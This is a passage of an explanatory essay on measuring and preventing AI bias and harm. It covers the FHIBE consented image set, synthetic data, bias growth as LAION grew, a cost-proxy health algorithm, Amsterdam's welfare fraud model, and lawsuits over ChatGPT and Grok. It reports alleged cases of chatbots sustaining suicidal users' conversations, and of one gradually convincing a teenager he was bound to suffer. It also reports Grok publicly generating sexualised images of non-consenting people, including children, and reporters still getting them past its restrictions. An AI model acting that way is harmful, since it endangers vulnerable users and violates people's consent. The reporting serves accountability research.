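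That October the New York Daily News reported that a contractor, Randstad, had hired workers to collect face scans for Google. Google wanted the scans so that its new phone would recognise a wide range of owners. Several workers said their managers had told them to look for people with darker skin, offer $5 gift cards, and hurry people past the consent form or describe the scan as a "selfie game". Some said Randstad had sent a team to Atlanta to approach homeless people. Google suspended the work and said it would investigate.

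The scans may well have made the phone work better for Black customers. A bias audit of the phone would have recorded that improvement but would not have shown how the company got the data.

### Photos collected with consent

Sony created a set of photos called the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to address these problems. In *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), Sony AI argues that biased AI starts with the data, which developers have mostly scraped from the internet without asking or paying anyone. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe Sony's alternative in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*.

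Sony's FHIBE dataset has 10,318 photos of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants sent in pictures of themselves and reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a face. They can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony has promised to replace the photos of anyone who leaves. Sony used an image generator to paint over passers-by and details such as number plates, and people then checked every picture. Sony required its suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that.

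To get the 10,318 photos, Sony bought 28,703 from three suppliers for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost about another $450,000. The total is roughly $74 per published photo, excluding the part-time work of 25 staff over two to three years. Even at $10.75 each, 400 million photos would cost $4.3 billion, and that is a small collection by the standards of today's image models. Sony therefore built FHIBE for testing models, and Xiang and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to collect data this way at the scale needed for training.

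Tests with the dataset have already shown that more data isn't always the right fix. Face verification software checks whether two photos show the same person. Three models were less accurate for people who use "she", and the researchers traced this to greater variation in their hairstyles. They suggest making the software less sensitive to changes in hairstyle rather than collecting more women's faces. Other software, which divides a face into parts, did worse on older people, largely because it handled grey and white beards badly.

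Some differences in accuracy between groups depended on the test set. Software for finding people in pictures was more accurate for people with darker skin on FHIBE and for people with lighter skin on FACET, an earlier test set. When the researchers limited their analysis of one such model to FHIBE photos that showed most of the body, they found no significant difference by skin tone. The apparent gap probably came from how people were posed or partly hidden. A company with only one of the two test sets might have collected more photos of the wrong group.

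The researchers also tested BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures. When they asked it what crime the person in a photo had committed, the model was more likely to give an offensive answer about people with African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin and people who use "he". Even a neutral question about someone's job sometimes produced "prostitute" or "drug dealer".

FHIBE is less useful for very specific groups. Dividing its photos by pronoun, age group, skin tone and detailed ancestry produces 1,234 groups, with a median of nine photos per group. One extra mistake in a group of nine raises its error rate by 11 percentage points. People in FHIBE also tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the picture, and on many tasks models did better on it than on photos from the web. A model with a low error rate on FHIBE may therefore make more mistakes on security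 camera footage.

### Artificial examples

The hospital could also invent rural patients. A common method for records, called SMOTE, takes two similar real ones with the same outcome and creates a new one between them:

new record = first + r × (second − first)

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose two rural patients were readmitted, one aged 70 with one earlier admission and the other aged 80 with three. If r is 0.5, the invented patient is 75, has had two earlier admissions and was also readmitted. This can stop a model from ignoring a small group, but it adds no facts. If none of the 900 rural records involves a farm injury, the invented records won't either.

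Image generators can draw on data beyond the organisation's own. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that a developer has added to real pictures. It then makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, guided by a caption such as "melanoma on dark brown skin". Before generating pictures, the developer can train the model further on the few real examples available. For text, a developer can ask a language model to write messages, or can fill in templates, as OpenAI did to teach its filter that mentioning a group isn't hateful.

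In *Augmenting medical image classifiers with synthetic data from latent diffusion models* (2023), Luke Sagers and colleagues tested whether artificial images could improve classifiers for skin disease. They generated 458,920 artificial images and trained classifiers on a mix of artificial and real ones. The artificial images made the classifiers more accurate when real images were scarce. But the gain levelled off at about ten artificial images per real one, and was much smaller than the gain from adding real images. A clinic with 100 real photos of a rare condition might gain something from adding 1,000 artificial ones, but very little from adding 10,000 more.

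Ira Ktena and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported in 2024 that adding generated images to training data improved diagnosis for underrepresented groups in tissue slides, chest X-rays and skin photos. The gains were largest on data from sources that the model had not trained on. A hospital would still need to test its own model on images from real patients in each group to find out whether it had improved.

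The main danger is that the generator has the same gaps as the data it learned from. In people with dark skin, melanoma often appears on the soles, the palms or under the nails. A generator trained mostly on pictures of light-skinned patients might darken the skin but leave the tumour on the back. A classifier trained on those pictures would learn to look for melanoma in the wrong places, and if the developer also tested it on generated pictures, the test would not reveal the problem.

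Generators also pick up social associations. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label almost 200 million images of people in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web. They then examined models trained on it, including versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They could predict 60 to 70 per cent of the models' gender bias with a simple formula based on how often men and women appeared with certain words in the data. An organisation that uses such a generator to add images of women to its dataset may also add the gender associations found in web data.

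Repeated use makes this worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each new model trains on the previous one's output, rare kinds of example disappear first. These include examples of people from small groups. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that developers could avoid this collapse by keeping the original real data in the training set. The hospital should therefore keep its 900 real rural records.

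### What happened when LAION grew

Most of the growth in training data has come from the web. LAION-400M appeared in 2021, and LAION-2B followed in 2022 with 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs. LAION-2B is part of LAION-5B, which turned out to link to illegal images. Developers have trained the same model designs on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, so researchers can compare the results.

In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) first ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from the smaller set and 12.8 million from the larger one. It flagged 0.298 per cent of the first sample as hateful and 0.344 per cent of the second, a rise of about 15 per cent. The researchers give a more cautious figure of 12 per cent to allow for sampling error. If the samples are typical, the number of such captions grew from about 1.2 million to 8 million.

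The detector makes mistakes. For example, it scored a caption joking that a man ought to burn his trousers as aggressive. But it made mistakes on both sets, so they probably don't explain the increase. A more important difficulty is that LAION also filtered the larger set less strictly. It kept a picture only if an existing model gave the match between picture and caption a high enough score, and it lowered the minimum from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger set, which may explain some of the extra hate.

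The next question is whether the models changed too. The models in these studies are of a type called CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. To classify a photo, a user writes several captions and the model picks the closest. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, gave CLIP models 597 plain portraits of volunteers and eight captions. One was "a photo of a human being", and the others used words such as "criminal", "suspicious person" and "gorilla". These are the shares of men whom each model labelled "criminal", first after training on LAION-400M and then after training on LAION-2B:

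| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

With more data, the larger model used the label far more often and the two smaller ones used it less. The 2023 study reported results only for the larger model, so its findings looked much more one-sided.

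In the larger model, a fall in "suspicious person" labels for Black men almost exactly offset the rise in "criminal" labels, so the model had largely replaced one insulting label with a worse one. The share labelled "human being" barely changed. In ViT-B-32, the "criminal" label became less common for everybody, but it fell much further for White men than for Black men, and the gap between them grew from 10 percentage points to 46. Someone who looked only at the rate for Black men would think the larger dataset had made this model fairer.

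The researchers accept that different labels or a differently worded caption could easily reverse the results. Seven of the eight choices were insults, and few people caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would call someone a criminal in ordinary use. They are better evidence of which insult each model associates most closely with which faces.

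In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) ran a broader comparison, using two face collections and captions about crime, warmth and competence. They measured skew, the relative gap between two groups. If a model labels 12 per cent of one group "criminal" and 8 per cent of another, the skew is (12 − 8) / 8, or 0.5. When LAION grew, 14 of the 24 skew scores in their table rose and 10 fell, although they write that every measure got worse.

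The clearest increase was in the larger model's racial skew on crime captions, which rose from 2.76 to 4.02 on one set of faces and from 2.18 to 4.64 on the other. On the first set, the larger model assigned crime captions to only about 3 per cent of faces, and a relative gap can be very large when both rates are small. In the smaller model, the skew fell from 1.64 to 1.30 on one set and rose on the other.

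These studies give good reason to doubt that more web data makes models less prejudiced, though they don't show that it always makes them more so. The work by Girrbach and colleagues suggests why more data may not help. In LAION-400M, pictures of men and of people who looked Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related content more often than chance would predict. If a developer collects five times as many pages from the same web, that association will probably be about as strong in the new pages, so the model will have five times as many examples to learn it from.

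People tend to judge strangers' trustworthiness or sexuality from their faces, although a face doesn't reveal either. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied 43 CLIP models and found that only those trained on the largest dataset reproduced this bias.

The size of a dataset may affect a model's bias less than the choice of data. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, examined 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They measured how much more closely each model linked one group than another with pleasant words and pictures. After they accounted for the family of datasets each model was trained on, the number of training examples made no significant difference. Models trained on data that developers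 had filtered to improve accuracy had stronger associations of this kind.

This is a weaker warning about curation than it appears, because the main analysis combined tests about people with tests of whether models associate flowers more positively than insects, and musical instruments more positively than weapons. A model that has learned more about the world should score higher on the tests that aren't about people. Those tests also showed the strongest links between association and accuracy, so some of the "bias" in the filtered datasets may only be a more positive association with flowers.

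### A study in which more data went with better results

In July 2026 a larger study reached a more favourable conclusion. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested whether 194 public models, trained on between 13 million and 12.8 billion examples, get the right answer when a misleading cue points to the wrong one.

In one test, the model had to recognise hair colour in the celebrity photos, in which few men are blond. In the other, it had to tell city cars from country cars, such as pickups, in artificial pictures where the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a traffic light, could suggest the wrong answer. Each combination of right answer and cues counted as a group, and the score was the model's accuracy on the group where it did worst, known as worst-group accuracy.

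Models trained on more data generally scored higher. The rank correlation between dataset size and score, which is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars. Making the model bigger was much less useful. Model size had a correlation of only 0.05 with the car score, and among models that differed only in size, the bigger ones scored 4.2 points lower on average.

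They also report that curation improved worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. The averages for some of the datasets show where that figure comes from and how far it can be trusted:

| Training dataset | Hair test | Car test |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, 13 million, unfiltered | 44.4% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool, 128 million, unfiltered | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool, 1 billion, unfiltered | 52.7% | 62.0% |
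| CommonPool, 12.8 billion, unfiltered | 82.1% | 60.8% |
| LAION-400M | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| LAION-2B | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| CommonCrawl, 2.5 billion, described as unfiltered | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| DFNDR, 2 billion, curated | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| MetaCLIP2, 2.5 billion, curated | 84.2% | 49.7% |

The 25-point gap is between DFNDR and CommonCrawl on the car test. On the hair test, the only one that involves people, the same two datasets are 0.3 points apart. MetaCLIP2, which is also curated, did worse than CommonCrawl on the car test. Each row averages a different set of models, so the gaps reflect the designs and training methods of those models as well as their data.

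The correlation with data size has a similar weakness. Newer models tend to have more data, but they also tend to process images in finer detail and use better training methods. Sarridis and colleagues compared some models with the same design and found that larger and curated datasets still tended to do better, but they don't give an average effect. Some of the correlation also comes from the smallest datasets, whose models are poor at everything. Those trained on 13 million examples recognised ordinary objects less than 4 per cent of the time. Going from almost no data to a billion examples clearly helps, but between LAION-400M and LAION-2B, the hair score fell by 3 points and the car score rose by 2.

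The LAION studies and this one therefore don't contradict each other. The hair and car tests have right answers, whereas no answer is right when a model is asked which neutral face looks criminal. More varied examples give a model a better chance of learning that some blond people are men. But a model that learns the web's patterns more thoroughly could get better at the first kind of task and worse at the second. The results from the 194 models are somewhat reassuring for a company that wants to sort photos by hair colour, but if its software describes strangers, it needs to test those descriptions.

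### What "representative" can mean

However an organisation enlarges its dataset, it will probably say that it wants representative data. "Representative" has at least three meanings, which lead to different datasets.

Suppose a hospital can afford 10,000 test records, and its patients belong to three groups with 90, 9 and 1 per cent of the total. It could match the population, collect equal numbers, or make sure that it has enough of each group to measure the error rate with some precision. For a test, the margin of error is roughly:

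margin = 1.96 × √( e(1 − e) / n )

Here e is the error rate and n is the number of records from the group. If the error rate is 10 per cent, the three choices look like this:

| Aim | Largest group | Middle group | Smallest group | Margin for the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the population | 9,000 | 900 | 100 | ±5.9 points |
| Equal numbers | 3,334 | 3,333 | 3,333 | ±1.0 points |
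| Enough for each group | 8,200 | 900 | 900 | ±2.0 points |

Matching the population gives the right overall error rate but little information about the smallest group. Equal numbers give a precise figure for every group, but the simple average is misleading. If the error rates are 5, 10 and 30 per cent, the average over equal groups is 15 per cent, while the rate across all patients is 5.7 per cent. The third choice suits most audits, as long as the hospital weights the groups when it calculates the total. The hospital can use a pilot to estimate how much training data is enough.

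FHIBE doesn't match the world's population, and Sony didn't intend it to. The table compares it with COCO, a popular collection of web photos, using rounded population figures:

| Region | World population | FHIBE | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 19% | 44.7% | 3.0% |
| Asia and Oceania | 60% | 40.6% | 11.4% |
| Europe | 9% | 4.4% | 34.2% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| North America | 5% | 6.0% | 48.3% |

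FHIBE has too many Africans by the first meaning, but their large share is an advantage by the third, because other collections include too few Africans to measure errors for them.

The choice of groups matters as much as the number of photos in each. A dataset with equal shares from every region could still consist mostly of young men. If a company tracks four characteristics with five values each, there are 625 combinations. Collecting 900 photos of each would cost about $6 million at Sony's price, so the company has to decide which combinations to leave out.

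The organisation that pays for the data usually makes these decisions. Sony recorded pronouns instead of gender identity, which it considered too sensitive to publish, and ancestry instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries. The EU's AI Act will require training data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" for their purpose, but it sets no numbers, so the system's maker will normally judge what is sufficient. The mix in scraped data depends on who posts captioned pictures online and on the minimum score a filter requires.

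Organisations rarely consult the people a dataset describes, who may know which differences matter. The hospital's managers might count rural patients as one group. A nurse at a rural clinic could tell them that seasonal farm workers and retired people come back for different reasons, and that the model would learn very little about the workers from 900 records mostly from retired people.

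## Harms that arise where none of the three measures looks

The nurse at the rural clinic might also ask why the hospital's model predicts who will come back, when the aim is to find people who need care. An organisation could use all three measures without considering that question, because they deal only with a model, a message or a dataset. People can also come to harm because of what an organisation chose to predict, where it used the system, how a long conversation developed, or what happened after a warning.

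### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex illnesses and use commercial software to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm of this kind at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm gave every patient a score, and the hospital automatically put forward those in the top 3 per cent for the extra help.

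The algorithm didn't use race, but at a given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the cut-off for the top 3 per cent, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, and hospitals treated that as a sign of how ill the patient was. Because Black patients have less access to care, the American system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients. The algorithm correctly predicted this lower spending and therefore gave Black patients lower scores.

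An audit could easily have missed this. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the people in the study and 17.7 per cent of those with the top 3 per cent of risk scores. Among 10,000 patients, that top group would include about 53 of the 1,200 Black patients (4.4 per cent) and 247 of the 8,800 White patients (2.8 per cent). Judged by these selection rates, the algorithm favoured Black patients. It would also have passed a calibration check, because Black and White patients with the same score later cost about the same. Adding more Black patients' records would only have improved its predictions of their low spending.

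The hospital could have found the problem by comparing the health of patients with the same score, using diagnoses and blood tests it already had. Obermeyer and colleagues did this, then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. (The paper's abstract is easy to misread as saying that 46.5 per cent of Black patients would get help.)

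The researchers also worked with the algorithm's maker on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This cut the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84 per cent. The change required a different outcome for the algorithm to predict but no new patients. However, recorded illness is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diseases, so the true gap could have been larger than the researchers measured.

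### A welfare model that changed direction

Amsterdam's welfare office chose a better target and tested its model far more thoroughly. Caseworkers had always decided which benefit applications to investigate, and the office's Smart Check system was meant to take over that decision. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, excluding gender, nationality, age and likely proxies such as postcodes.

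The first version still treated groups differently. These figures come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
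| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the base rates differ. By these figures, about 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the others deserved investigation.

The city chose the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from applicants with a non-Western nationality and more to those from applicants with a Western one. It did the reverse for the other applications. On applications from 2021 and 2022, the gap nearly disappeared. Amsterdam announced in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did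 on almost all sensitive characteristics.

From June to August 2023 the city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems. The city stopped the project in November.

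The model probably flagged too many people because a threshold that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction, and some of the change may be due to chance. If half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the women and 8.2 per cent of the men, the relative difference would be 22 per cent, but z would be only about 1.2, well short of statistical significance.

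The audits also covered only the groups the city had thought to check. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting by nationality widened this gap. The city told reporters that it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city to abandon the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everybody was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits and had not applied. Comparing error rates could not have answered either of them, because both questioned whether the city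 should be looking for suspects at all.

### Warnings about a user in danger

A filter can also detect danger without anyone doing enough about it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, say this happened to their son. In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in August 2025, they allege that the company's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his ChatGPT conversations for self-harm. According to Tech Policy Press, 181 of those flags had a confidence above 50 per cent and 23 were above 90 per cent. Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times, according to the complaint (Fortune, 2025).

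The parents also allege that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations but never did, although it used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, the company says that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

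If the parents' figures are right, a better threshold would have made little difference, because even a strict one of 90 per cent would have produced 23 alerts about one teenager. The two sides disagree mainly about how OpenAI should have responded. OpenAI points to its repeated advice to get help, while the parents think it should have ended the conversations or brought in a person.

Deciding how to respond to a user in distress is hard, because ending the chat may leave them alone and a police visit can frighten or endanger them. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not refer self-harm conversations to law enforcement at the time, although it flagged threats against other people.

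In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending five minutes a week on each person would require about 2,500 full-time reviewers. OpenAI could reduce the work by counting warnings for each account and starting with accounts that had many high-confidence warnings. It has taken a step in this direction for teenagers, with parental controls that can alert a parent when its systems detect acute distress.

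The conversations in a later case, still unproven, would have been much harder for a filter to flag as dangerous. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, and gradually convinced him that someone of his character was bound to suffer. A filter that checks messages one at a time would pass most messages about Stoicism. The family also alleges that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he began to express suicidal thoughts.

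A bias audit would help little in either case, because a chatbot could respond equally badly to every group. A more useful test would run long conversations with a simulated user who gradually becomes distressed, and record what the whole service does after the first, tenth and hundredth warnings.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI, as the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability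 law.

In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself. The judge ruled on the case's overlap with the state cases, not on whether ChatGPT was to blame (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states' main charge is deception. The states allege that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were harmful, and that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. If courts accept this argument, a company that advertises its safeguards may have to show that they work.

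### Undressing strangers on X

The social network X caused a different kind of harm by adding a feature. In late December 2025, users found that they could reply to a stranger's photo and ask xAI's Grok to change the person's clothes. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or less. Grok posted the pictures publicly, often in replies that the women and their followers could see. Some of the pictures showed children.

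The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The second estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so it could be off by a fifth either way. The group did not see the prompts, so it could not tell how many of the 3 million started from a photo of a real person.

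xAI's rules already forbade pornographic pictures of real people. A content filter could have enforced that rule and blocked the worst images, but it can't see whether someone has agreed to a picture. A woman may want to see herself in a new bikini, and the same image is abusive if a stranger orders it. If a company allows bikinis, its filter will let both through. An auditor who counted the pictures by sex would have found that most of the victims were women, but producing as many pictures of men would have been no remedy. A larger dataset might have made the fakes more convincing.

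The harm came mainly from letting anyone alter anyone else's photo without permission and showing the result in public. X could have limited the feature to people's own pictures, or asked the person who posted a photo before letting others edit it. It had reason to expect trouble, because in August 2025 consumer groups had asked American authorities to investigate a "spicy" mode in xAI's image generator.

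X first responded on 9 January 2026 by limiting image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office called insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later. X then said it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still got sexualised pictures, even when they told it the people in the photos had not consented.

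On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation, partly into whether X had properly assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them. That question is more useful than how accurate the filter was, because X could have answered it before anyone was hurt.

### Is the algorithm the right thing to examine?

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness is a property of an organisation's whole decision-making system, including its staff, its rules and the people it judges, so it is a mistake to ask whether the algorithm alone is fair.

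Even if ProPublica had found that COMPAS had equal error rates across racial groups, courts would still have been jailing people for crimes they might commit in future. They would also still have been using risk scores that defendants could barely understand or challenge.

Narayanan's other main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers check whether the tools predict who will do a job well. A tool that scored people at random would pass a bias audit. When journalists tested a tool that scored video interviews, the same video got a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf. Narayanan adds that employers use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs, such as shop and call-centre work. An audit that compares groups within one tool can't show that applicants for better-paid jobs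 rarely face it.

The people who use a score can also change its effect. After Kentucky gave judges risk scores for defendants, White defendants benefited more than Black ones. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities. An auditor who looked only at the scores would not have found the cause.

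A common reply is that people are biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, asks why anyone should hold software to a higher standard than human staff. Before piloting its Smart Check model, Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The city dropped Smart Check and went back to those caseworkers, and Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that this was also a decision. The city has promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

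Software is also easier to inspect than human judgement. Paired tests work less well on a caseworker, who may remember the first version of an application or be in a better mood when the second arrives. Narayanan himself accepts that bias is easier to measure in a centralised automated system than in a traditional one.

The reply gives a strong reason to measure the human process that software would replace, but it does little to justify auditing the software alone. A fair comparison has to include the staff, investigations and appeals in both the human process and the one that uses software, which is close to what Narayanan wants.

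He overstates when he writes that algorithms' statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Obermeyer and colleagues found a serious harm by comparing statistics for two groups, and changing the algorithm's target removed most of the gap. They succeeded because they compared how ill people were, which mattered to the patients, as well as checking how well the algorithm predicted costs.

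### Pilots, appeals, incident reports and stopping

Organisations can find some of these harms earlier by running a silent pilot, in which the model scores real applications but staff make the decisions without seeing the scores. The organisation then checks every case that the model or the staff flagged, plus a random sample of the rest to find out what both missed. This gives error rates for the model and the staff on the same people.

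Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening in Amsterdam's pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. But the Pulitzer Center story says a person also reviewed each application.

A pilot also has to be big enough to detect a real difference. The city would have needed about 4,000 women and 4,000 men, five times as many applicants as it had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between 10 and 8.2 per cent. An organisation that can't run a pilot of that size should say in advance which gaps will be too small for it to detect. It should also decide which results would end the project before anyone has a disappointing pilot to defend.

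Appeals help once a system is in use. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, and many fell into debt. Narayanan blames harms of this kind more on the lack of explanations and appeals than on statistical gaps between groups. He thinks organisations resist offering explanations and appeals because both require staff, and saving on staff is a major reason to automate.

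An appeal corrects one decision, but the organisation can learn more by counting successful appeals by reason and by group. If many of them involve the same mistake, such as confusing two people with similar names, the fault probably affects others who never appealed. The counts will still leave out people who didn't know software was involved or who lacked the time or confidence to object. New York's experience with complaints about hiring software shows how few people may complain.

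Some complaints can't wait for an ordinary appeal. One woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI says it suspended his account the day it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer says the company had refused to act for months, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. In another lawsuit, filed in May 2026, Paul Hebert alleges that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications in 2025, Tech Observer reports.

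An incident log would help settle disputes like these. For each serious report or flag, staff would record when it arrived, who saw it, what they did and how long they took. The company could then track the share of urgent warnings that got a response within an hour. Managers would learn more from this than from the number of messages the filter flagged. The company should log near misses too, because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Some patterns will appear only if organisations share their logs, just as no single employer can see that every other employer has rejected the same applicant.

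An organisation can also decide not to deploy a system, which costs least if it decides at the start. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. City councillor Elisabeth IJmker wondered whether the city could have hired people to talk to residents instead. Benefit recipients had told the city to stop more than a year before the pilot began.

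Whether stopping a system reduces harm depends on what replaces it. In Amsterdam, applicants went back to caseworkers who had their own biases, so the city still had to improve that process. X had no older service to return to, and the women whose photos strangers were altering would have lost nothing if X had withdrawn the feature on the first day.
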